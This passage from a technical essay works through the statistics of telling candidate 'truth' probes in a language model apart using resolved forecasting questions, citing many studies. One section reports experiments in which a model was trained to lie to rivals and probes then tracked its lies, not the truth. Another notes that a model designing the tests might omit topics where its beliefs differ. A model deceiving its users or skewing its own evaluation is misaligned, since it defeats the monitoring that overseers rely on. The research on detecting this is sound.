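Invented cases avoid this problem because their author decides what is true. For example, two prompts could both describe a gauge stuck at 3.8 meters and a river that nobody will visit until rain has washed the banks clean. In one prompt, an unannounced release from an upstream dam also raises the river above four meters. The record, current-belief and later-belief candidates should all give "no" for both prompts, because the gauge is stuck and nobody in the story expects the flood or ever learns of it. Only the model-belief candidate's output should differ between the prompts.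 The study of Noor and the milk suggests that even a small model can make such distinctions.

A feature that only detects what the prompt states would change its output too. The tester can make that change less likely by giving the volume of water and the shape of the channel, so that the model has to work out the height. Even then, the test shows only what the feature tracks inside a story. The same feature might track public opinion on questions about next month's election, so the tester still needs real outcomes to measure its accuracy there.

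## How many resolved questions does it take?

Outcomes arrive slowly, so before sealing any forecasts, a tester should work out how many outcomes to collect. With two candidates that answer yes or no, the number needed depends on how often they disagree and how often the better one is right when they do.

### Only the disagreements count

Suppose that candidates A and B answer the same 1,000 questions and agree on 950 of them. They are both right or both wrong on each of those 950, so only the other 50 can show which candidate is more accurate. On each of these, one answers yes and the other no, so exactly one is right. If A is right on 35 and B on 15, A has 20 more correct answers overall, whether they got 900 or 400 of the shared answers right. The shared answers can still be used to check whether both candidates are worse than a dummy baseline.

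Let p be the chance that A is right when the two disagree. If neither is better, p is 0.5 and each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test (1947) ignores the agreements and calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses an exact version of this test to compare fine-tuned language models with the original models on the same items.

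Testing both candidates on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If A and B disagree on 5% of questions and A is right on 70% of those, A's overall accuracy is two percentage points higher than B's. Testing A and B on separate sets would take about 6,500 questions in each set to tell 71% from 69%. With shared questions, about 740 are enough. *AIA Forecaster* makes a similar point about Brier scores. A paired comparison can detect that one forecaster is always 1% closer to the outcome, even though the separate margins of error around the two averages would probably overlap.

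### Calculating the number

The tester first has to choose two probabilities, commonly a 5% chance of declaring A better when the candidates are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage if it is real (the test's *power*).

Let n be the number of disagreements. If p is 0.5, A wins n/2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the tester declares A better if its wins reach

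n/2 + 1.645 × √n/2

If A really has an advantage, it wins np on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). To have 80% power, the threshold must lie 0.842 standard deviations below that average:

n/2 + 1.645 × √n/2 = np − 0.842 × √(np(1 − p))

Dividing both sides by √n and rearranging gives

n = [(0.822 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.7, the numerator is 1.208. Dividing by 0.2 gives 6.04, and squaring that gives 36.5, so the test takes 37 disagreements. A must win at least 24 of them, which a fair coin would do 4.9% of the time. At a disagreement rate of 0.05, getting 37 disagreements takes 37 / 0.05 = 740 randomly chosen questions.

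| Chance p that A is right in a disagreement | Disagreements | Questions if they disagree on 20% | On 5% | On 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 617 | 3,085 | 12,340 | 61,700 |
| 0.6 | 153 | 765 | 3,060 | 15,300 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 185 | 740 | 3,700 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 75 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 40 | 160 | 800 |

The bell curve is an approximation that slightly underestimates how many disagreements are needed when the number is small. For p = 0.8, an exact calculation gives 18 instead of 15. The table also assumes that the tester said beforehand which candidate should be better. Without that prediction, the 5% has to cover mistakes in both directions, and p = 0.7 takes 47 disagreements instead of 37.

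The tester can run both candidates to measure the disagreement rate before any question resolves. But p is unknown until the questions resolve, so the tester has to choose the smallest advantage worth detecting. A test designed for p = 0.7 has low power if p is actually 0.6, because A would then win 24 or more of the 37 disagreements only about a third of the time.

A Bayesian update needs fewer disagreements if the only two hypotheses are that A is right in 70% of them and that B is. Each disagreement then provides about half a bit of evidence on average, so nine are typically enough for odds of 19 to 1. The test above needs about four times as many because it also has to rule out a tie. Two equally good candidates are a real possibility, so 37 is the safer number to plan for.

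### When the candidates give probabilities

Candidates that give probabilities can differ slightly on every question instead of completely on a few. Suppose A's probability a is correct and B gives b. The expected evidence for A from one question, in bits, is

a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also gave the model-belief candidate's penalty when the question was resolved using a faulty gauge. If the forecasts are close, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

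| A's forecast (correct) | B's forecast | Expected bits per question | Questions to reach 19 to 1, on average | Questions to rule out a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.326 | 13 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 36 | 130 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 146 | 594 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.007 | 578 | 2,375 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 3,680 | 15,432 |

The figures for ruling out a tie use the same 5% and 80%. They follow from a formula that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derived for comparing an AI's Brier score with that of a market price. If an event's true chance is q, the difference between the two scores on that question has a variance of

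4q(1 − q)(a − b)²

This is zero when a = b, so a forecaster that copies the market provides no information about its skill. For events with an even chance and forecasts that differ from the market by 0.15, they calculate that it takes about 348 questions to detect an average advantage of 0.02 in Brier score, and 1,392 to detect 0.01. Even a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would have an average advantage of only 0.15², or 0.0225, so the 348 figure applies to a forecaster that is nearly perfect.

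In practice, A's probability will rarely be exactly correct. If A gives 0.6, B gives 0.5 and such events happen 55% of the time, the expected evidence for one over the other is almost zero, however many questions resolve. Two candidates in the same model may well be this hard to separate, since both draw on the same knowledge. If both are also well calibrated and rarely differ by more than a few percentage points, several thousand questions may not be enough to tell them apart.

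### What a hundred or two hundred questions can show

Recent benchmarks give an idea of the precision to expect. The table below includes the contest between bots and professional forecasters on Metaculus. It also includes *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tested whether language models can predict how other models' training will turn out, and *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tested whether models forecast better after seeing one another's forecasts.

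| Comparison | Questions | Measured difference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots against professionals, second quarter of 2025 (Metaculus) | 93 | Bots 20.03 points behind | 95% interval: 11.41 to 28.63 behind |
| Bots against professionals, spring 2026 (Metaculus) | 99 | Bots 1.25 points behind | 95% interval: 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead |
| Claude Opus 5 against a specialized learning-curve model (*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*) | 147 | Claude 0.03 ahead in skill score | 95% interval: 0.03 behind to 0.11 ahead |
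| Diverse models with shared information, before and after deliberation (*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*) | 202 | Log score better by 0.020 | p-value of 0.017 |

About a hundred questions were more than enough to detect the large gap of 2025 but far too few to detect the small one of 2026. The width of the spring interval implies that the difference between the teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If that is typical, detecting a gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take around 1,300 questions, and detecting the 0.26-point gap that Wilson reported for the summer would take around 30,000.

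The deliberation study reports that the smallest effects it could detect with 80% power in a two-sided test ranged from 0.023 to 0.061 in log score, depending on how the models were set up. The one significant improvement was 0.020, smaller than the study could reliably detect. Its p-value was 0.017, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 1.7% of the time. The improvement may be real, but underpowered studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

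The spring contest also shows why the tester should decide in advance whether to count wins or compare log scores. The professionals had 64% of the wins, and fair coin flips would give them at least that share less than 1% of the time. But the bots won by larger margins, so the two sides' average scores were statistically indistinguishable. The log score is the better measure for choosing between candidates that give probabilities, because it accounts for the size of each win.

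Supplying enough questions is becoming easier. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that generated 1,499 questions and resolved all but five as yes or no. At a 5% disagreement rate, a set that size contains about 75 disagreements. That is enough for p = 0.65, which needs 67, but only half the number needed for p = 0.6.

### One election can settle many questions

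All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose A and B disagree on 37 questions about next year's taxes, tariffs and student loans, and all of A's answers depend on one party winning the election while all of B's depend on the other party winning. If the first party wins, A may be right on all 37. The calculations would count this as overwhelming evidence for A, although A may have been right about only one thing, the election result.

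*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a coin flip that forecasters cannot see. A second coin then has a 2/3 chance of heads on every toss if the hidden flip was heads, and a 1/3 chance if it was tails. A careful forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss. A reckless one assumes the hidden flip was heads and always gives 2/3. If that assumption is right, the reckless forecaster gains about 0.08 bits per toss over the careful one, so after 100 tosses the Bayesian update favors it by nearly 300 to 1. If the assumption is wrong, it loses about 0.25 bits per toss. The careful forecaster would do better over many hidden flips, but all 100 tosses depend on the same one.

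A standard correction converts n questions into an *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the evidence from two questions in the same group. If 37 disagreements come in groups of about five with a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 37 / 3, or about 12, independent ones. To get the equivalent of 37 independent disagreements, the tester would need 111 disagreements, or 2,220 questions at a 5% disagreement rate. Adding more questions to the same groups soon stops helping. With ten groups and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20.

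Repeated measurements create groups too. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) drew two batches of 200 questions from ForecastBench and counted 791 yes-or-no answers, because each question generated from data resolves on several dates. These answers are not all independent. If a share price is higher than today's after 30 days, for example, it is more likely to be higher after 90 days too.

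A clustered bootstrap is one way to get realistic margins of error. An ordinary bootstrap builds a new test set of the same size by drawing questions at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the candidates. It does this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. A clustered bootstrap draws whole groups instead. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* does this with groups of related training runs. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) draws single questions but keeps together the five forecasts a model made for each one. It found that training a model to improve its log score lowered its Brier score by 0.0207, with a 95% interval from 0.0116 to 0.0304. A frozen probe gives practically the same number every time it is run on a fixed prompt, so repeated readings would add nothing.

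The bootstrap is unreliable with few groups. A cruder method is to count the groups in which each candidate did better. Even if A wins every group, there must be at least five groups to reach the 5% standard, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row 6% of the time. Paleka and colleagues recommend using separate test periods and making new forecasts at the start of each, so that a given election is undecided in only one period. They also suggest generating larger sets of questions, but warn that an event like the Covid-19 pandemic is likely to affect nearly every question about the world.

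### Comparing more than two candidates

The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one will look good by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If the tester names one candidate in advance and compares it with seven rivals, each comparison has to meet a threshold of 0.7%, which at p = 0.7 takes 65 disagreements instead of 37. If the tester names the winner only after seeing the outcomes, there are 56 possible pairs of winner and loser, and each comparison takes 95 disagreements.

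The number of disagreements needed grows slowly as the list of candidates gets longer. A named candidate with 1,023 rivals needs about 137 disagreements with each, less than four times the number needed with a single rival. The same question can count toward many comparisons, so a long list is less of a problem than one rival that almost never disagrees with the named candidate.

The Holm–Bonferroni method, which *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* also uses, is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, and it never detects fewer differences.

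Comparisons that are not corrected for multiple testing are hard to interpret. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models predicted how 30 business ventures would do. Of the 253 pairs of forecasters, 96 differed significantly at the 90% level. If everyone had been equally good, we would expect about 25 such pairs, so some of the differences are probably real, but we can't tell which from the count.

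Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were shown. Two appeared to have before correction for multiple tests, but about two would be expected by chance even if none of the 90 forecasters that were not clearly worse than the price had a real advantage. Neither result was significant after correction for all 527 tests. Dominus still reports the uncorrected p-values, 0.004 and 0.017, because other people had singled out these two forecasters, an AI system from Cassi and the superforecasters' median, before the analysis. For the same reason, a tester should write down which candidate is supposed to be the model's belief before the questions resolve.

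The superforecasters' score on the market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, so it is unsurprising that the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between their score and that of Cassi's system (p = 0.41).

### Stopping early

An ordinary significance test produces too many false positives if it is repeated as results come in. Someone who applies a two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will declare a difference between two equal candidates about 19% of the time.

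In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets the tester check the results after every disagreement. To test p = 0.5 against p = 0.7, the tester starts with a ratio of 1. Each time A wins a disagreement, the tester multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each time B wins, by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the ratio reaches 16, the tester declares A better. If it falls below about 0.21, the tester stops without declaring A better. These limits come from the chosen error rates of 5% and 20%, since 80%/5% is 16 and 20%/95% is about 0.21. Nine straight wins for A would end the test in A's favor, and four straight losses would end it against A.

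If p really is 0.7, this takes about 23 disagreements on average instead of 37, and if the candidates are equal it takes about 15. At a 5% disagreement rate, that means about 460 questions in the first case and 310 in the second, instead of 740. Real tests run slightly longer on average, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. A particular test can take much longer than the average, so the tester needs enough questions in reserve.

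Wald's test also assumes that disagreements are independent, so a group of disagreements that depends on one election should change the ratio only once. The tester should apply the test, like any stopping rule, only to batches that have passed their deadline.

### When more data cannot help

The table of sample sizes omits a disagreement rate of zero because no number of questions would be enough. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies this case and calls it *perfect aliasing*. In perfect aliasing, two labels are the same on every example used to fit a probe, so those examples cannot show which label the probe has learned.

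In Jayabahu's experiments, a prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks the model for it. The model should give the true value to an ally and the other value to a rival. It answers in a letter code that changes from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by learning which letter comes next. On ally trials the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to detect one is exactly the same calculation as training it to detect the other, whether there are 350 trials or 350 million.

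Jayabahu rewarded the language model Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Probes trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every true 1 above every true 0. The same probes scored 0.994 as detectors of the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth, so the model still contained that information despite the 0.006 score.

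The second set of probes was trained on about twice as many examples as the first, and Jayabahu did not compare the two sets with equal numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probes may have been detecting a retained copy of it rather than anything the model had computed.

A probe can still learn truth when the aliasing is perfect. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under one system prompt with a probe trained under a variant of that prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally trials under the variant, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080. A tester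 could not have discovered this difference with any number of ally trials.

If two candidates agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of such questions. Collecting 37 disagreements would then take at least 12,000 questions, and no number would be enough if the candidates never disagree. It makes more sense to look for a kind of question on which the candidates should differ, as Jayabahu did by adding rival trials. Those trials helped because Jayabahu knew the secret value without relying on the model's answer. To separate the model-belief candidate from the record candidate, a tester likewise needs cases where the record is wrong and the tester can learn the truth another way.

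## Which questions and experiments are worth paying for?

Reading a frozen candidate takes very little compute, while finding out what happened may take a laboratory experiment or a long wait. A tester can therefore run the candidates on thousands of draft questions and find out the answers only to those that will help to tell the candidates apart. If the candidates disagree on 5% of the questions, for example, this can mean resolving 37 questions instead of about 740.

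### Expected information gain

We can learn more from testing some disagreements than others. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of information to measure how much we can expect to learn from an experiment. This measure is called the *expected information gain*, and *Bayesian experimental design* usually means choosing the experiment that scores highest on it.

The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p, it is

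H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information gain from a test is the uncertainty about which candidate is right before the test, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. If the test has two possible outcomes and each candidate definitely predicts one of them, the gain is 1 bit when the outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain.

Suppose the model-belief and current-belief candidates are equally likely to be right, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. In test A, a chemist makes a new compound to see whether it melts below 200 degrees. The model-belief candidate assigns a probability of 0.9 to a yes and the current-belief candidate assigns 0.3, so the overall probability of a yes is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, a yes would raise the probability that the model-belief candidate is right to 0.45/0.6, or 75%, and a no would lower it to 0.05/0.4, or 12.5%. The uncertainty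 would be 0.811 bits after a yes and 0.544 after a no, which averages 0.704 when weighted by the chance of each result. The expected gain is therefore 0.296 bits.

There is a quicker way to get the same number:

expected gain = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

| Test | Model-belief | Current-belief | H(average forecast) | Average of H | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: melt the compound | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 bits |
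| B: will the central bank raise its rate? | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.007 bits |
| A coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two calculations agree because, on average, we learn as much about which candidate is right from seeing the outcome as we would about the outcome from knowing which candidate is right. This is why the quantity is also called *mutual information*.

The coin toss has the most uncertain outcome in the table but provides no information about the candidates. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with the game 20 Questions, where a player guesses a famous person's identity. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is uncertain by 0.89 bits, but it would still be uncertain by 0.88 bits if the player knew who the person was. Asking it therefore gains about 0.01 bits of information, compared with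 0.80 bits for asking whether the person is European.

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, gave an early rule for choosing the next experiment to tell several candidate models apart. For each pair of models, the rule adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their predictions in both directions and multiplies the sum by the two models' current probabilities. The total over all pairs is an upper bound on the expected gain. The bound is 0.66 bits for test A and 0.015 bits for test B, which overstates both gains but ranks the tests in the same order.

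### What is the answer worth?

Ginebra (2007) points out in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that measures of information usually leave out the experiment's cost. The simplest correction is to divide the information gained by the cost. Test A yields about 40 times as much information as test B, so B is better value only if it is more than about 40 times cheaper. If the compound costs $2,000 to make and melt, resolving the question about the central bank is worth at most about $50. Matching test A would take about 50 independent questions like B, rather than 40, because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones showed.

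Lindley's aim was to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. For a tester who has to make a decision, a bit of information is worth only as much as it improves that decision. Suppose a developer will install one of the two candidates as a monitor, and installing the right one is worth $100,000 more than installing the wrong one. At even odds, the developer has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. Test A raises that chance to 80%, so it is worth $30,000. Test B raises it to 55%, so it is worth $5,000. For this decision, B is worth a sixth as much as A although it provides only a fortieth of the information, because the developer has to install one of the candidates and even a slight reason to prefer one helps.

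Suppose the developer is already 95% sure of the model-belief candidate. Test A would still provide 0.068 bits of information, but even a no would leave that candidate at 73%, so the developer would install it anyway. If no further tests are planned, test A is worth nothing. Even a test that settled the matter would be worth only $5,000, because it would have a 5% chance of preventing a $100,000 mistake. But if the developer refuses to install any candidate with a probability below 90%, a no would change the decision, so test A would be worth something.

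*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that the same framework can maximize the expected value of any stated goal, so the tester can measure an experiment's value in dollars instead of bits. Information gain is more useful when many later decisions will depend on the result and nobody yet knows what they are.

### One test at a time, or several ahead?

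Choosing the most informative test at each step can yield less information overall. Suppose that a compound is equally likely to be an acid or a base, and that both candidates give these same odds. One laboratory procedure works on acids and another on bases. The right procedure shows for certain which candidate is correct, while the wrong one gives a random yes or no. Checking whether the compound is an acid does not help distinguish the candidates, so its expected gain is zero. Running either procedure without checking has an expected gain of 0.19 bits. A tester who looks only one step ahead therefore skips the check, and can expect at most 0.5 bits after two tests. A tester who checks first can then run the right procedure, and gains a full bit from two tests.

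Planning ahead quickly takes a lot of computing. For one yes-or-no question, the tester only has to average the candidates' forecasts and their entropies, which is easy even with thousands of candidates. But a tester who wants to choose 20 of 200 draft questions has about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets, each with about a million patterns of outcomes. If the outcome is a measurement, such as a melting temperature, the tester has to average over all the candidates for every simulated temperature to find how probable it was. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the standard method usually needs at least 1,000 times as much computing to reduce its mean squared error by a factor of 100. An ordinary simulation needs 100 times as much, and some newer methods match that rate.

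A common shortcut builds the set one question at a time, always adding the question that increases the total expected gain the most. If the outcomes are independent once we know which candidate is right, the shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. The acid example doesn't meet that condition, because both procedures depend on the same unknown fact. Most forecasting questions don't make other questions more useful in this way, so the shortcut should usually be good enough.

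### How well do recent methods work?

Choudhury and colleagues' method, BED-LLM, has a language model propose questions and possible answers for 20 Questions. It discards answers that conflict with what the player has already learned, then calculates how much information each question is expected to provide. Across six models and three categories, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for a good question. The explicit calculation mattered, since with GPT-4o guessing celebrities, BED-LLM succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 50% when GPT-4o got the same kind of list and had to pick the most informative question itself.

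Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, found a smaller benefit from BED-LLM, with only modest gains on a small reasoning model. In some categories it did worse than the same model without reasoning, and it took 2,376 seconds per game. The model they trained to reason its way to informative questions did better in most categories and took 39 seconds per game. Training the model to look two steps ahead helped a lot on a task built like the acid example, but only a little in ordinary games.

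A study of biology experiments is closer to a test of candidate truth features. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave each method a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain cell line, and 16 related experiments with hidden results. The method then chose which result to reveal. The first experiment yielded 0.155 bits when chosen by expected gain, at most 0.062 when chosen by a prompted model, and 0.023 when chosen at random.

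Igoe and colleagues measured these gains using the beliefs of a model from the same family as the one that guided the choices, which may favor their method. Their method led to only a slightly higher probability for the correct answer than Claude Opus 5 did. They also treated all experiments as equally expensive, and name accounting for cost as a natural next step.

### What if every listed candidate is wrong?

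Expected information gain is calculated as if one of the listed candidates gave the correct probabilities. Suppose instead that 60% of compounds like the one in test A melt below 200 degrees, and that the search found no candidate that gives 0.6. Updating will still favor the candidate that gives 0.3, although its forecasts are half as high as they should be. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) explains that Bayesian updating in such a case settles on the option closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may still be far from the truth.

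Choosing questions for maximum expected gain makes this worse, because it favors questions that best separate the wrong answers over questions that would expose the problem. If both candidates assign a probability of 0.9 to a kind of event that happens only 20% of the time, the calculated gain is zero and the tester never asks about it. In an example from Rainforth and colleagues, which fits a straight line to data, the expected gain is always highest at the two ends of the range, so the tester never takes the measurements in the middle that could reveal a curve.

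Kriz and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a model on a list of 100 animals that were all mammals. On that list, "Is it a mammal?" has an expected gain of about zero, although it is an excellent question about animals in general. The trained model did worse than the untrained one at guessing animals that were not mammals.

A faulty river gauge can also make the calculated gain misleading. A question about the jammed gauge's reading splits the four candidates two against two, so its calculated gain is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, even though the reading will rule out the candidate that is right about the river. The tester should exclude such questions or adjust each candidate's forecast for the chance that the instrument fails.

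One way to check whether every candidate on the list is wrong is to compare the winner's score with the score expected if its probabilities were right. If the probability of a yes were 0.3 for each of 100 compounds, a candidate that gives 0.3 would have an expected total log score of about 88 bits, give or take 6. With 60 yes answers, it scores 125 bits, which shows that the winner is wrong too. This check can only detect errors on the kinds of question the tester asked.

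The tester can also add a dummy candidate before choosing the questions, instead of only when scoring them. For example, a base-rate dummy might give a probability of 0.2 to the events to which both candidates give 0.9. If the dummy has a 10% chance of being right, asking about one of these events has an expected gain of 0.16 bits instead of zero. A dummy will not help with an error that it shares with the candidates, so it is also worth choosing some questions at random.

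Statisticians have proposed more general remedies. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) scores experiments separately on how informative they are, how well they work if the model is somewhat wrong, and how well they would reveal a failure of the model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game in which nature picks the worst outcome probabilities it can. The method has to limit how far those probabilities may depart from the model, because otherwise nature could make every experiment useless. Choosing that limit well requires some idea of how wrong the candidates are. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes the updating rule. Its reported results are about as good as the usual method's when the model is right, and generally better when the model is wrong.

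None of these methods can find a missing candidate. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) address this by having a language model propose new equations based on where the current ones fit badly. In one run, the correct equation was not on the initial list but was added after nine observations. When all the existing features do badly, a tester could similarly search the activations for new ones and then test those on fresh outcomes.

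### Disagreements are not a fair sample

Choosing questions on which the candidates disagree doesn't bias the Bayesian update if one of the candidates is right and the tester chooses before seeing the outcomes. But the candidates' accuracy on those questions is a poor estimate of their accuracy in general.

Suppose two candidates disagree on 500 of 10,000 draft questions. The tester resolves 100 of these disagreements and 100 of the other 9,500 questions. The better candidate is right on 70 of the resolved disagreements and its rival on 30. Both are right on 90 of the 100 resolved questions where they agree. Their raw accuracies are 80% and 60%, but these figures overweight disagreements, which make up half of the resolved questions and only 5% of the pool.

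*Active testing* is the practice of choosing which test items to label and then correcting for the choice. The basic correction gives each resolved question the weight

weight = 1 / (N × q)

where N is the number of questions in the pool and q is the chance of picking that question on a given draw. Here q is 0.5/500 for each disagreement and 0.5/9,500 for every other question, so the weights are 0.1 and 1.9. The better candidate's estimated accuracy is (70 × 0.1 + 90 × 1.9)/200, or 89%, and its rival's is 87%. The better candidate still wins, but by two percentage points instead of twenty.

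This simple weight assumes that the tester may draw the same question twice. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) gives a version for drawing each question at most once. If the tester draws M questions in all, the weight of the m-th is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here q is the chance of picking that question from those still left. If every remaining question is equally likely to be picked, all the weights are 1. On average, the weighted result equals the result for the whole pool.

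The correction works only if every question has some chance of selection. A tester who resolves only the questions on which the candidates disagree can't recover general accuracy, because no weight can make up for questions that were never eligible. Very small chances also cause trouble, since a single unlikely pick gets an enormous weight. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes in a small share of uniformly random picks. It also scores each item as if a readily available prediction of its label were correct, and uses these scores to reduce the noise. In a forecasting test, the market price could serve as that prediction. If the estimates from predicted and actual labels have a correlation of 0.8, the best adjustment removes 64% of the variance.

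In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used active testing to estimate how well language models classify text. The typical error of their estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling. In one case, however, the method did badly on film reviews, and they found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss were mislabeled. Choosing questions on which the candidates strongly disagree may have the same weakness, because ambiguous wording makes disagreement more likely. The tester should check the wording of these questions before sealing the forecasts, without regard to which candidate the check might help.

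The best questions for choosing a candidate often differ from the best ones for measuring its accuracy. *Active Testing* (2021) found that mutual information is a poor guide for choosing questions to measure a model's error, because it ignores outcomes that are hard for every candidate to predict, and those outcomes still count toward accuracy. A tester who wants to do both should set aside part of the budget for each.

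### Who should propose the experiments?

An AI system may be the best available designer of experiments, especially in a subject like chemistry. The results on BED-LLM and on biology experiments suggest letting the AI propose experiments but choosing between them with an explicit calculation. The tester should not leave updating on the outcomes to the AI either, because Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested overreacted to new evidence. One untrained model's updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified.

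Yuh and colleagues directly compared the two ways of choosing. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of 12 equations, one of them correct, and 20 observations. The model picked the correct equation 79.3% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a numerical calculation. The calculation was much better on two of the four benchmarks and somewhat worse on the other two. All the experiments were simulated.

In a sealed test, the calculation uses the frozen candidates' forecasts, so the designer cannot inflate an experiment's expected gain by misjudging its value. But the designer still controls which experiments are on the list. If the designer is the model under test, or a close copy, it might leave out topics where its beliefs differ from what people will later think. The gain calculation cannot show these omissions because it ranks only proposed experiments.

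As a precaution, the tester can also collect proposals from people and unrelated models, and calculate the expected gain separately for each pair of candidates. If every proposal would do little to distinguish the model-belief candidate from the record candidate, for example, the tester can ask for experiments aimed at that pair. Someone should also understand how each experiment works before the tester pays for it, since an experiment can interfere with what it is supposed to measure.

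## What does waiting cost, and can withheld data replace it?

Even well-chosen questions take time to resolve. A sealed test on next year's events can't have complete results until next year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### Will the model still be in use?

AI companies replaced their models quickly in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade another model's answers. By October, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) was using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to sort old books by date. Suppose a tester at Anthropic had sealed Sonnet 4.6's forecasts in April on 740 questions with deadlines spread evenly over a year. By October, only half the questions would have resolved. At a 5% disagreement rate, the tester would have about 18 disagreements instead of 37, and the chance of detecting a candidate that is right in 70% of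 them would fall from about 80% to 53%.

The tester can keep the old model and finish the test, but the result may not apply to the model's successor. The role-playing study found that further training of the same model can rotate the truth direction a long way. A model trained from scratch has different activations, so the old probe won't work on it. The tester can repeat the search on the new model, but then has to work out which new candidate corresponds to the old winner. Only the questions on which the old winner and its rival disagreed can help identify the match, and on some of those a better-informed model should disagree with the old winner because the old winner was wrong.

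A test is worth less the longer its result takes, because people have to make decisions in the meantime. Suppose installing the right monitor is worth $100,000 more to the developer than installing the wrong one, and this benefit builds up evenly over the six months that the model is in use. If each monitor is equally likely to be the right one, a test that settles the choice is worth $50,000 on the first day and $25,000 after three months. After six months it is worth nothing, unless the result also helps with the next model.

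A frozen model's knowledge also goes out of date. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated forecasting questions from daily news and found that models became less accurate as their training data aged, even when they could retrieve articles. If a tester keeps giving new batches of questions to the same frozen model, informed people will keep up with events and the model won't, so a model-belief candidate that would have won in January could lose in December.

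### Why not ask only quick questions?

Questions that resolve within a month would avoid most of these problems with waiting, but they aren't typical of the questions people care about. Questions about sports results, share prices and votes in parliament resolve quickly, while it can take decades to learn whether a drug has a rare side effect or whether a new kind of bridge is durable.

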